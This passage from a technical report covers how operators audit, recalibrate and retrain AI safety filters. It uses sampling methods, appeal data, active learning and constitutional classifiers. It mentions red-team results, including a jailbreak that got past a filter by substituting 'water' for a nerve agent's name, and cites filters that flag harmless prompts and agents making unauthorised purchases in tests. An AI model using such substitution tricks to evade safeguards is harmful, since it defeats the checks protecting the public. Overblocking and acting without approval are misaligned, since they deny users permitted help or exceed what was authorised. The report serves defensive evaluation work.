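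The filter's scores can reduce the work. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 20,000 outputs that scored just below the threshold. The operator can sample that group more heavily and give each miss a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all misses found

An output with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten outputs when it is selected, so on average it counts as one. Horvitz and Thompson published this method for sampling with unequal chances in 1952.

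| Unflagged outputs | Number | Misses | Reviews | Weight of each miss found | Misses found on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 80 | 7,200 | 2.8 | 28.8 |
| All the rest | 969,110 | 20 | 25,000 | 38.8 | 0.5 |

This takes 32,200 reviews and gives an estimate with a standard error of about 30 misses, the same as a purely random sample of 99,000. If 95 of the misses were just below the threshold, about 13,000 well-allocated reviews would give the same standard error.

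*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind that Pinterest has used every day for over a year. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that even the safest-looking items have some chance. A language model labels the selected items, and people check some of its labels. For three policies, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

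In the team's simulations, a less accurate risk score left the estimates correct on average but widened their margin of error by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few unlikely items then carried very large weights.

Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a platform can calculate recall from the prevalence of violating posts by dividing the number of violations it acted on by the estimated total. In their simulations, sampling by classifier score made this practical.

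They were responding to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but does not define the term. The reporting template now also includes precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports to use this template, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content, but 99.96% recall for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues question whether YouTube's figures are comparable, and platforms may have calculated recall in different ways. Still, the gap between accuracy and recall is expected when violations are rare and a filter misses many of them.

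### Harmful content that looks safe to the filter

Weighted sampling works well when most misses score just below the threshold. It helps much less with content that the filter scores as clearly safe, such as a dangerous request written in code words or in a language missing from the training data.

In the table above, the 25,000 reviews of lower-scoring outputs would find no misses about 60% of the time. The operator would then estimate 80 misses and a recall of 92%. But finding no misses in a sample of 25,000 is consistent with as many as 116 among the lower-scoring outputs, so recall could be as low as 82%. Dropping those 25,000 reviews would make the audit much less work, but it would then be unable to find the misses with the lowest scores.

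In LatchBio's tests of the filter Shieldstral, hazardous biology tasks scored lower on average than routine ones, so reviewing mainly items just below a threshold would probably find fewer misses than random sampling. An operator can reduce this risk by also choosing items using something other than the filter's score, such as the score of a very different filter or an account's history.

### Retraining on the filter's own flags

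Using flagged items to retrain a filter can make its gaps worse. When experts overturn flags on a certain kind of output, retraining lowers the filter's scores for similar outputs, and many of these fall below the threshold and no longer reach the experts. If the experts were right, this removes false flags. If they were wrong, perhaps because they failed to recognise a new kind of attack, the filter stops flagging that attack. The experts then can't correct their mistake as they could with a repeated false flag, because the missed outputs don't come up for review.

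Suppose that 950 of the example's 1,000 bad outputs are of familiar kinds, and the filter catches 895 of them. The other 50 are disguised in a new way, and the filter catches five of those. Over the next few months, the operator retrains the filter on expert verdicts and halves false flags from 9,990 to 4,995. Meanwhile, attackers learn the disguise, and half of the 1,000 bad outputs now use it. If the filter's chance of catching each kind stays the same, it catches 471 familiar outputs and 50 disguised ones.

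| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 900 | 521 |
| False flags | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 52% |

The operator can see the first three rows. Precision has risen and false flags have halved. The fall in correct flags might look like good news too, because it could also happen if fewer people were asking for harmful things.

Most of the evidence for this loop comes from other fields. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller et al., 2015) cites work showing that continually retraining a detector of malicious JavaScript on its own output labels was infeasible. Expert verdicts are better than a detector's own labels because they can correct false flags, but if experts see only what the detector flags, their verdicts cover the same limited set of items.

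Insurers face the same problem because they can establish fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a trade-off between catching known kinds of fraud and learning about new ones. It proposes investigating the most suspicious claims often but not always, and giving the least suspicious a small chance of investigation. A weighted audit sample applies the same approach to a content filter, so an operator can use one set of reviews both to estimate recall and to find new training examples.

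### How tests on selected data can mislead

Even an operator who tests a filter on labelled data can overestimate it if the data came from items that resembled known violations. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NAIJAHATE*, measured this effect for hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Hateful tweets are so rare that researchers usually look for them with keywords. The team built training data partly in this way and partly by labelling tweets that a model considered likely to be hateful. It then tested models on three sets of tweets:

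- tweets held back from the training data;
- about 2,000 tweets to which the models gave high scores;
- 30,000 tweets chosen at random, of which only 49 were hateful.

The best models had an average precision (a summary of precision across all thresholds) of 83–90% on the first two sets but only about 34% on the random one. Models trained elsewhere did even worse. GPT-3.5 fell from 60% on the high-scoring tweets to 3% on the random ones, and Google's Perspective API fell from 60% to 4%. These models are now old, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to how current filters perform.

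Part of the drop is the base-rate effect, since only 0.16% of the random tweets were hateful, compared with about half of the high-scoring ones. But the hate speech in the random sample was also different. There, 93.8% of the hateful tweets had none of the researchers' keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword-based sample, so a test built from keyword matches would have left out nearly all of the random sample's hate speech.

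The random sample also shows how much hateful content can score far below a threshold. Moderators who read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find 60% of the hateful ones. Reading the top 10% would raise this to only 76%, leaving about a quarter of the hateful tweets among the 90% with the lowest scores. That quarter is only about a dozen of 49 hateful tweets, so the exact share is uncertain. Without the random sample, the researchers could not have estimated it.

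### What appeals can show

Users often appeal when a service blocks or removes something, and a successful appeal is good evidence of a false flag. But the share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals, so it can differ from the filter's error rate.

In the shared example, suppose reviewers decide every appeal correctly. If 5% of wrongly flagged users and 10% of correctly flagged users appeal, about 500 of 590 appeals succeed, or 85%. If those shares are 1% and 20% instead, about 100 of 280 succeed, or 36%. The filter has the same 1% false-flag rate and 8% precision in both cases, so the difference comes only from who appeals.

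Platforms now publish large amounts of data on appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of 2025, the share reversed ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

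Comparing reversals with all the moderation actions that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the same round of reports gives a very different picture.

| | TikTok | YouTube, including ads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complaints | 15.4 million | 7.0 million |
| Share of complaints reversed | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| Decisions reversed | 7.1 million | 0.7 million |
| Actions on the platform's own initiative | 258.7 million | 78.2 million |
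| Reversals as a share of actions | 2.8% | 0.9% |

TikTok reversed its decision in nearly half of complaints, but those reversals amount to less than 3% of its actions. Calculating the false-flag rate would instead require dividing by all acceptable posts, including the vast majority that TikTok never touched.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by Meta employees, shows that the number of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of wrong removals, regardless of who chose to appeal. In its example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, so the platform missed its target of at most 3%. This conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves unjustified, for instance because the platform restored content as a goodwill gesture.

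This argument works only if the appeals and removals come from the same group of decisions. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for automated moderation, so 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong. Reversals equal to 2.8% of actions seem to contradict that, but some may concern decisions by people, decisions from earlier months or content that TikTok had left up. TikTok's totals are also inconsistent, since it submitted only 169.2 million of these actions to the EU's public database. Agarwal and colleagues consider such mismatches the most likely explanation when the two figures conflict.

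A low number of successful appeals does not show that a filter is accurate. Users may not bother to appeal, and a platform can reduce the number by granting fewer appeals. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded, which may discourage other users from complaining. If the people who decide appeals apply a rule wrongly in the same way as the filter, they will reject appeals that should succeed.

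Independent reviewers avoid some of these problems, but they see an even more selective set of cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 74% of the decisions it could review in the year to September 2026, up from 59% in its previous report (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). That rise does not show that moderation got worse, because the number of disputes also grew greatly. The centre could also judge only cases in which it had the content, and it received just two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google.

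### User reports, red-team tests and incidents

Appeals mostly concern items that a service acted on, so they reveal few misses. User reports of harmful content can reveal more. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports set a maximum for recall, just as successful appeals set a minimum for wrong removals:

recall ≤ correct removals ÷ (correct removals + confirmed misses)

If a platform removes a million items and confirms another 140,000 violations from user reports, its recall is at most 87.7%. It could be far lower, since users may not have reported most of the violations the platform missed.

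The same caution applies to a high success rate for reports. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which users had reported a suspected scam and the platform had left it online. These were real misses, but the cases came from people who cared enough to take the dispute to an outside body, so they don't show what share of all scams the platforms missed. At Pinterest, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, and Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report violating content because they were looking for it.

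User reports are much less likely to reveal missed content on chatbots than on social media. A hateful post may offend thousands of people who can report it, but often the only person who sees a chatbot's dangerous answer is the one who asked for it, and that person has good reason to keep quiet. Users whose harmless questions were blocked do have reason to complain, so user feedback, like verdicts on flagged items, tends to push an operator towards a looser filter.

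In a red-team test, people deliberately try to get harmful content past a filter. Within days, they can find a gap that random sampling might not find in years, and they can recognise a miss because they know what they were trying to obtain. But the share of attacks that succeed depends on the testers' skill, time and choice of targets. One success in 198,000 attempts, as in Anthropic's test of its final cascade, therefore does not mean the filter misses one harmful request in 198,000. Red-team tests are also less informative if the operator has already tuned the filter on the same attacks.

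Incidents are the most direct evidence that a miss mattered, but an operator learns of them only after the harm has happened or an outsider has raised the alarm, and only if someone connects them to the service. An attacker may also have used several tools. For the most severe harms, such as a biological attack, an operator cannot wait for incidents. Such attacks are rare anyway, so a year without one is weak evidence that the filter works.

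Statisticians sometimes use a method called capture–recapture to estimate a total from two incomplete sources. If an audit found 50 misses, user reports found 40 and 20 were in both, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100. This assumes that a miss found by one source is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, obvious misses are easier for both to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Agarwal and colleagues refuse to use the method to estimate wrongful removals for this reason, calling the estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness". The method would be least reliable for misses that neither auditors nor users recognise as harmful.

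## Using verdicts to change the filter

After a batch of expert verdicts, the quickest change an operator can make is to adjust the filter's threshold. Retraining the filter takes longer, and it works better if the operator has chosen carefully which items the experts review. Rewriting the rule and retraining the filter from the new text usually takes longest.

### Recalibrating the threshold

The operator can use expert verdicts to convert a filter's raw scores into estimated probabilities of a violation. The operator sorts the reviewed outputs into bands by score and works out what share of the flags in each band the experts upheld. If they upheld 12 of the 80 outputs that scored between 0.6 and 0.7, a score in that band means about a 15% chance of a violation, not 65%. The operator then compares this figure with a cut-off that depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. If a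 miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the filter should keep flagging scores in this band.

With only 80 verdicts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, and the bottom of that range is below the cut-off. With 320 verdicts and the same share upheld, the range would narrow to about 12–19%. Expert errors also affect the estimate. If experts uphold 5% of false flags and overturn 10% of correct ones, as assumed earlier, an upheld share of 15% means that about 12% of flags are correct.

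The operator can get more from the same verdicts by fitting one curve to all the scores. A common choice, called Platt scaling, is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

where the operator picks the values of a and b that best fit the verdicts. With only two numbers to estimate, a few hundred verdicts may be enough, provided they cover the whole range of scores. Verdicts on flagged outputs don't, so lowering the threshold takes an audit sample.

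Recalibration also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Suppose 20 of the 80 outputs were about virology and experts upheld 10 of them, while the other 60 were about school biology and experts upheld two. The same score then means a 50% chance of a violation in virology and a 3% chance in school biology. With a cut-off of 10%, the filter should flag the virology outputs and pass the school biology ones, but no single score threshold can do both. The operator can set a separate threshold for each topic if software can identify the topic reliably, but otherwise needs to retrain the filter.

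### Retraining on verdicts

A traditional filter is trained on examples that people have labelled under the written rule, not on the rule itself, and verdicts supply more examples. Flagged content becomes an example of a violation if the reviewer upholds the flag, or of acceptable content if the reviewer overturns it. Overturned flags are especially useful because they show acceptable content that the current filter misclassifies as violations, whereas obviously harmless content, such as a cake recipe, adds almost nothing to the training.

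The review queue is still a poor training set by itself. In the shared example, it has eleven acceptable outputs for every violation and no missed content. Nearly all the acceptable outputs are on sensitive subjects, so a filter trained only on the queue could learn to score those subjects as safe. The operator therefore adds the verdicts to the older training data, along with a random sample of ordinary traffic, and retrains the filter. The new scores won't mean the same as the old ones, so the operator also has to recalibrate the threshold.

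*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of this loop for an early filter, OpenAI's 2022 moderation system. It describes how easily a filter can learn a false pattern from a few unbalanced examples. The training data had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful, and the filter sometimes classified the phrase alone as hate. Expert verdicts could cause the opposite mistake. If experts overturned 17 of 21 flags on answers that mention a vaccine strain, the retrained filter might pass almost anything that mentions one.

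Wrong labels also make the filter worse. To find them, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They audited a random sample of the items where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the items where the two differed.

Retraining can take far more verdicts than recalibration. OpenAI found in 2025 that tens of thousands of good labels could still produce a better filter than its newer methods. At ten minutes each, 10,000 expert verdicts would take one person about 208 eight-hour days. This gives operators a reason to have a language model do most of the labelling and save experts for checking its labels.

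*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 on German TikTok comments about immigration. The crowdworkers' labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, and GPT-5.2's labels for about 26,000 cost $28. Classifiers trained on each set were tested against human judgements, and the larger GPT-5.2 set gave better results with three of the four base models. Crowdworkers are not specialists, so the result is only weak evidence about labelling in virology.

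The classifiers trained on machine-made labels also made 11–39% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. If a service sends only uncertain items to human reviewers, they would therefore find fewer of the mistakes made by a filter trained on machine-made labels.

In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose using feedback in two ways to improve a filter that stops employees from leaking company data. They would recalibrate its thresholds in response to false flags, and widen its coverage in response to misses by adding new terms and retraining its classifiers. This is a reasonable starting point, but they did not test it. Their experiments used fixed versions of the filter on synthetic data, and none supports their statement that feedback reduces false positives by 34% a month. In one of their three tests, the filter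 flagged 78.6% of the harmless prompts, so such feedback would have had many errors to correct.

### Choosing what to review next

In active learning, the current filter helps choose which items people label next. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks items with scores near 0.5, because a verdict on one of these should change the filter more than a verdict on an item it already classifies confidently.

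Markov and colleagues combined three ways of choosing. They scored a large random sample of OpenAI's traffic with the latest filter and then took

- some items at random, to keep part of the data representative;
- some from those with high scores, which were likely violations;
- some from those with scores closest to 0.5.

To measure the benefit of selecting which items to label, researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 items from live traffic, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the filter. They then repeated the process, choosing the items at random.

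| Share of chosen items | Random | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| No violation | 96.57% | 59.54% | 0.6 |

A random batch of 2,000 would contain less than one hateful threat on average, and an actively chosen batch would contain about 13. The resulting filter was better in every category, and up to ten times better in the rare ones. But the experiment tested the mixture as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from labelling uncertain items and how much from labelling high-scoring ones.

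Lawyers had a similar method before content moderators did. In a lawsuit, a team may have to find nearly every relevant document among millions, and in technology-assisted review a classifier learns from each batch the lawyers read and chooses the next. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, applied this to abusive comments on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site ASKfm. They counted the cost of finding 80% of the abusive items as

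total cost = items reviewed during training + further top-scoring items needed to reach 80% recall

An operator can use this cost to see when to stop training. More training reviews improve the ranking, which reduces the second term, but eventually each batch adds more to the cost than the better ranking removes. For one rare kind of abuse, that happened after about 44 batches of 100.

Actively choosing which items to review reduced review effort by 20–55%. When abuse was fairly common (13% of comments), uncertain items were much better for training than top-scoring ones, which were too alike. When abuse was rare, the two methods did about equally well, since even the top-scoring items were uncertain. True recall was available at every step of the simulation, but a real operator would have to estimate it from a labelled random sample, which requires more review.

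Google used a version of active learning to cut a language model's training data by a factor of up to 10,000 without losing performance, according to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A model first labels a large pool of data. Clustering then finds where its positive and negative labels overlap, and experts label only examples from those areas.

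Hakimi and colleagues, however, tried four ways of choosing comments and found that none reliably beat random choice. Uncertainty sampling usually scored slightly higher, averaging 0.658 against 0.647 when people did the labelling. Their pool of comments explains much of the difference from OpenAI's result. A language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, and about a fifth of the rest were hostile, so a random batch contained plenty of useful examples.

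A queue of flagged outputs has already been through a filter, so picking the most uncertain outputs from it will probably add little. An operator stands to gain more by searching the unflagged traffic, where violations are rare.

### A bare label or a label with a reason

An expert who overturns a flag usually knows why, but a label alone doesn't record the reason. "Acceptable" could mean that the answer was too vague to help anyone, or that the rule exempts vaccine research. The filter has to infer the reason from other examples.

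*General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reviewers' explanations add to their labels. The model looks at photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses and decides whether each scene complies with a safety rule, violates it or falls outside it. People labelled the photographs on which the model was unsure or inconsistent, and the model's confident answers served as labels for the rest. In a second version, people also explained their decisions, for example by pointing out that a worker handling chemicals had no face mask. When the model judged a new photograph, the system showed it the most relevant earlier explanation.

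| Setting | Human labels | Score with labels only | Score with labels and reasons | Score with about 4,000 human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | 863 | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.837 |
| Construction | 1,008 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| Warehouse | 961 | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.750 |

The score is an F1 averaged over the three possible answers. Reasons raised it by four to seven points in every setting, and in two of the three, the model with reasons did better than one with four times as many human labels and no reasons. Small differences may not mean much, since the model with 4,000 labels did worse than the one with 961 in the warehouse row. The comparison also matches the number of labels but not the time people spent, and writing an explanation takes longer than choosing a label. But an expert who has already spent ten minutes on a virology transcript would probably need only another minute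 to write down the reason.

A bad explanation can do more harm than a bad label because it affects every similar case. Ng and colleagues therefore kept a new explanation only if the model's answers on earlier photographs stayed stable.

Experts can give reasons by answering specific questions instead of writing free text. Hakimi and colleagues split their question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The share of comments about welfare and economic competition that GPT-5.2 labelled as hostile fell from 62% with a single question to 34% with two, almost exactly the human rate. Experts can also compare items. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank items or pick the best example, which cut learning time by more than 57% in a task on the sentiment of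 words.

### Turning written rules into training data

If experts' reasons show that they keep overturning flags the written rule supports, someone has to change the rule, because more labels under it won't help. For a traditional filter, this used to mean relabelling thousands of examples, but a language model can now write new examples.

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers this way in 2025. For example, its constitution allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude generated many prompts and answers for each class of content, and the team translated some of them and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks to add variety. The team trained an input filter and an output filter on this data, and added a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor to limit false flags.

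After changing the constitution, the operator generates new examples for the affected classes and trains again, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. A handful of verdicts may be enough, because they only have to reveal a faulty clause, and the new examples come from the constitution's text. Attacks can also prompt changes. In a public test of the 2025 filters, one attack succeeded by replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water", and a developer could generate thousands of examples with similar substitutions. Anthropic says it can adapt the constitution rapidly to new attacks, but it left the filters unchanged throughout that test.

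The method doesn't guarantee a good balance between missed content and false flags. Anthropic's prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless questions. In automated tests, an improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

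Generated examples can also carry the wrong labels. Markov and colleagues added twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, and for part of it they assumed that a prompt asking for harmful text had produced harmful text. The filter got worse. They suspect that the wrong labels degraded a model that already had a large set of good ones. Today's models follow such prompts much more reliably than GPT-3, which they used, but it would still be sensible to have experts check a sample of the generated examples before training.

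Language models can help draft the rules too. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a short description of a subject and had it search the web and write a moderation policy. In several subjects, filters using the agent's text did about as well as filters using sections written by experts.

### Filters that read the rule

The filter doesn't need retraining if it is a language model that reads the rule each time it judges an item. A verdict can then lead to a change in the rule's wording, which applies from the next request.

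OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) sets out a loop for this:

1. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the two differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the rule and clarify the wording.
4. GPT-4 labels the examples again, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied.

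OpenAI said this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours. An operator with a lot of traffic can then train a much smaller filter on GPT-4's labels, which brings back the retraining step but not the human labelling.

By 2025 OpenAI was using a successor, the safety reasoner described earlier, on live products. The company trained it partly by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts under a given policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that the company often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

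That announcement also released open models that work in the same way, and others followed in 2026. The filter in *Shieldstral* (2026), one of those LatchBio tested, takes its rule as a question about a safety concern. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a model that must base its decision on whichever policy is active. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) offers a fast mode for screening and a slower mode, meant for people who audit its decisions, that cites the categories an item violates.

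Editing the policy text works only if the filter follows it, and the evidence that it does is mixed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to classify each item correctly under several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3% of items and OpenAI's internal safety reasoner for 52.2%. OpenAI also warns that the models' visible reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so an expert who rewrites a clause because of it may be fixing something that didn't cause the error.

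*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that adding detailed definitions and exceptions to a bare list of labels roughly halved the share of posts that general-purpose models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Filters built for safety did worse. Llama Guard 4, which has fixed categories, reached an F1 of only 0.24 on random posts when given the policy of the social network Bluesky, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Shieldstral flagged 34% of random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

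When two of the general-purpose models had to cite the rules behind their decisions on a set of already moderated posts, each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the set. Still, an operator who edits a rule should test the filter on known cases to check that the edit changes its decisions.

A filter can also use past verdicts directly as precedents. In the same experiments, models received earlier moderation decisions in place of detailed rules. Gemini 3.5 did almost equally well with either (F1 of 0.59 with decisions and 0.60 with rules), but the decisions cost 2.7 times as much to process.

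*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that avoids most of that burden. CaseLaw keeps a library of 40,000 labelled cases and finds the 16 most similar to each new post. Each of these counts as a vote for its own label if the similarity passes that case's threshold. If no case passes, the post goes to a person. Before adding a case, the operator chooses its threshold by checking how it would affect recall and the false-flag rate on known posts. A single verdict can therefore take effect without retraining. When the policy changes, however, the operator has to find and relabel every affected case. In a test with 50,000 posts, one policy change altered the correct label for 10,000.

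### Checks before release

Whichever method the operator uses, the changed filter may be worse than the old one in ways that the new verdicts don't reveal. The first check is to run both filters on a fixed test set of reliably labeled items that the operator hasn't used for training or for setting the threshold, and compare their recall and false-flag rates. After a rule change, experts have to relabel the affected test items, or the test will count decisions that follow the new rule as errors. The set also needs fresh items from time to time, because an operator who keeps adjusting a filter until it passes the same test eventually fits the filter to that test.

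The second check is a shadow run of the new filter on live traffic, after which experts review the items on which the two filters disagree. Content that both filters miss adds equally to each one's misses, so

change in misses = violations only the old filter flags − violations only the new filter flags

Doing the same subtraction with acceptable items and reversing the sign gives the change in false flags. Experts can therefore compare the filters without searching nearly a million unflagged outputs for rare misses, but they won't learn how many violations both filters miss.

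Both checks need separate results for each topic. Suppose that, of the 1,000 bad outputs in the shared example, 800 concern cybersecurity and 200 concern biology. Experts have overturned thousands of flags on harmless programming help, and the operator retrains the filter on their verdicts. Many of those harmless answers were step-by-step technical instructions, so the retrained filter gives lower scores to step-by-step instructions in general, including laboratory protocols.

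| | Missed, old filter | Missed, new filter | False flags, old filter | False flags, new filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 80 | 40 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Biology | 20 | 60 | 2,990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 4,000 |

The new filter has the same overall recall as the old one, 90%, and raises 60% fewer false flags, but its recall in biology has fallen from 90% to 70%. A test set with only 20 biology violations might not reveal this, because the old filter would catch about 18 and the new one about 14, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200 violations, they would catch about 180 and 140, a difference very unlikely to be chance. In the shadow run, the filters would disagree on at least 2,000 biology outputs a day, and reviewers would find among them at least 40 violations that the old filter caught and the new one missed.

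An early version of OpenAI's filter treated phrases such as "black women" as hateful, so Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples. Many filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. Average precision for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, and the mean across all eight categories rose from 0.38 to 0.46. For graphic violence, however, average precision fell from 0.165 to 0.093, which generally means that the filter misses more content when the same share of its flags are correct. Adding 60,000 labelled items from real traffic later raised the graphic violence score to 0.443.

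Results by group matter for the same reason. Markov and colleagues found that their filter could still give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay". An operator can test for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In the TikTok study, every version of the language models labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. This barely affected the overall scores because there were so few such comments.

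An operator who finds a problem like the one in biology can keep the old filter for biology and use the new one for cybersecurity. Alternatively, the operator can use the new filter for both, lower its threshold for biology alone, and accept more false flags there until retraining with more biology violations restores recall.

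## Using verdicts to change the input handling and the generating model

When an expert upholds a flag, the filter has worked, but the service still produced a bad answer. Preventing similar answers requires changing how the system handles such requests before the model answers, or changing the model itself.

Suppose someone asks a health-education assistant, "What's the most paracetamol you can take in a day?" The assistant gives the usual adult limit, and the filter flags the answer under a rule against dangerous advice about medicines. Any of four faults could lie behind that flag:

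- **A bad answer.** The user had said earlier that the medicine was for her six-year-old, and the model gave the adult limit anyway.
- **A request that needed clarifying or routing.** The user never said who would take the medicine, and a child's limit is different. Or the user had written about wanting to die, and the conversation should have gone to a model trained for that.
- **A wrong flag.** The user is a healthy adult, and the answer matches the leaflet in the packet. The filter gave a high score to a drug's name next to a quantity.
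- **An unclear rule.** The rule forbids "individual medical advice" but doesn't specify whether the limit printed on a packet counts.

A verdict of "violation" or "acceptable" can't separate these cases, so the reviewer has to record more.

| Fault | What the reviewer records | What the operator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | The wrong sentence, the fact the model failed to use, and a corrected answer | The generating model |
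| Clarifying or routing | The missing fact, or the earlier message that called for a different model | The input handling |
| Wrong flag | The clause the filter applied, and why the answer falls outside it | The filter |
| Unclear rule | Both readings of the clause, and the verdict under each | The rule |

The reviewer also needs to see what the model received. If the app cut the message about the six-year-old from the start of a long conversation to save space, retraining the model would be pointless. The operator can check this by adding the missing fact to the request and running it several times. The fault is in the input handling if the answers are then right, and in the model if they are still wrong.

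Several faults can occur together, and a single bad answer may be due to chance. Changing an instruction after one verdict is reasonable, but retraining a model calls for a pattern across many verdicts.

### Changing what happens before the answer

The main changes to input handling reduce different errors.

| Change | Error it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Bad answers caused by missing facts | An extra message for every user who gets the question |
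| Added instruction | Bad answers of a kind the operator can describe | Worse answers where the instruction doesn't fit |
| Fallback to another model | Harm from dangerous requests, and the damage done by each false flag | Weaker or slower answers |
| Access for verified professionals | False flags on expert work | Identity checks, delays and people who don't qualify |

Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 questions a day about paracetamol limits that don't mention an age, and 50 of them concern children. Asking every user for the patient's age would prevent up to 50 wrong answers, but the 950 users asking about adults would also have to send an extra message. The assistant could instead give the adult limit, state clearly that it doesn't apply to children, and ask for age and weight only if the patient is a child. Neither approach does much to prevent deliberate misuse, because users can lie.

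Operators can add an instruction to every request within minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such instructions as easy to modify but less powerful than further training. A test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference. Models worked as agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told them when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before buying something. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the overall rate of unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra, which OpenAI had trained to take more care with such actions, had less room to improve, and its overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The test covered actions rather than dangerous text, and the figures don't include how often the models interrupted users unnecessarily.

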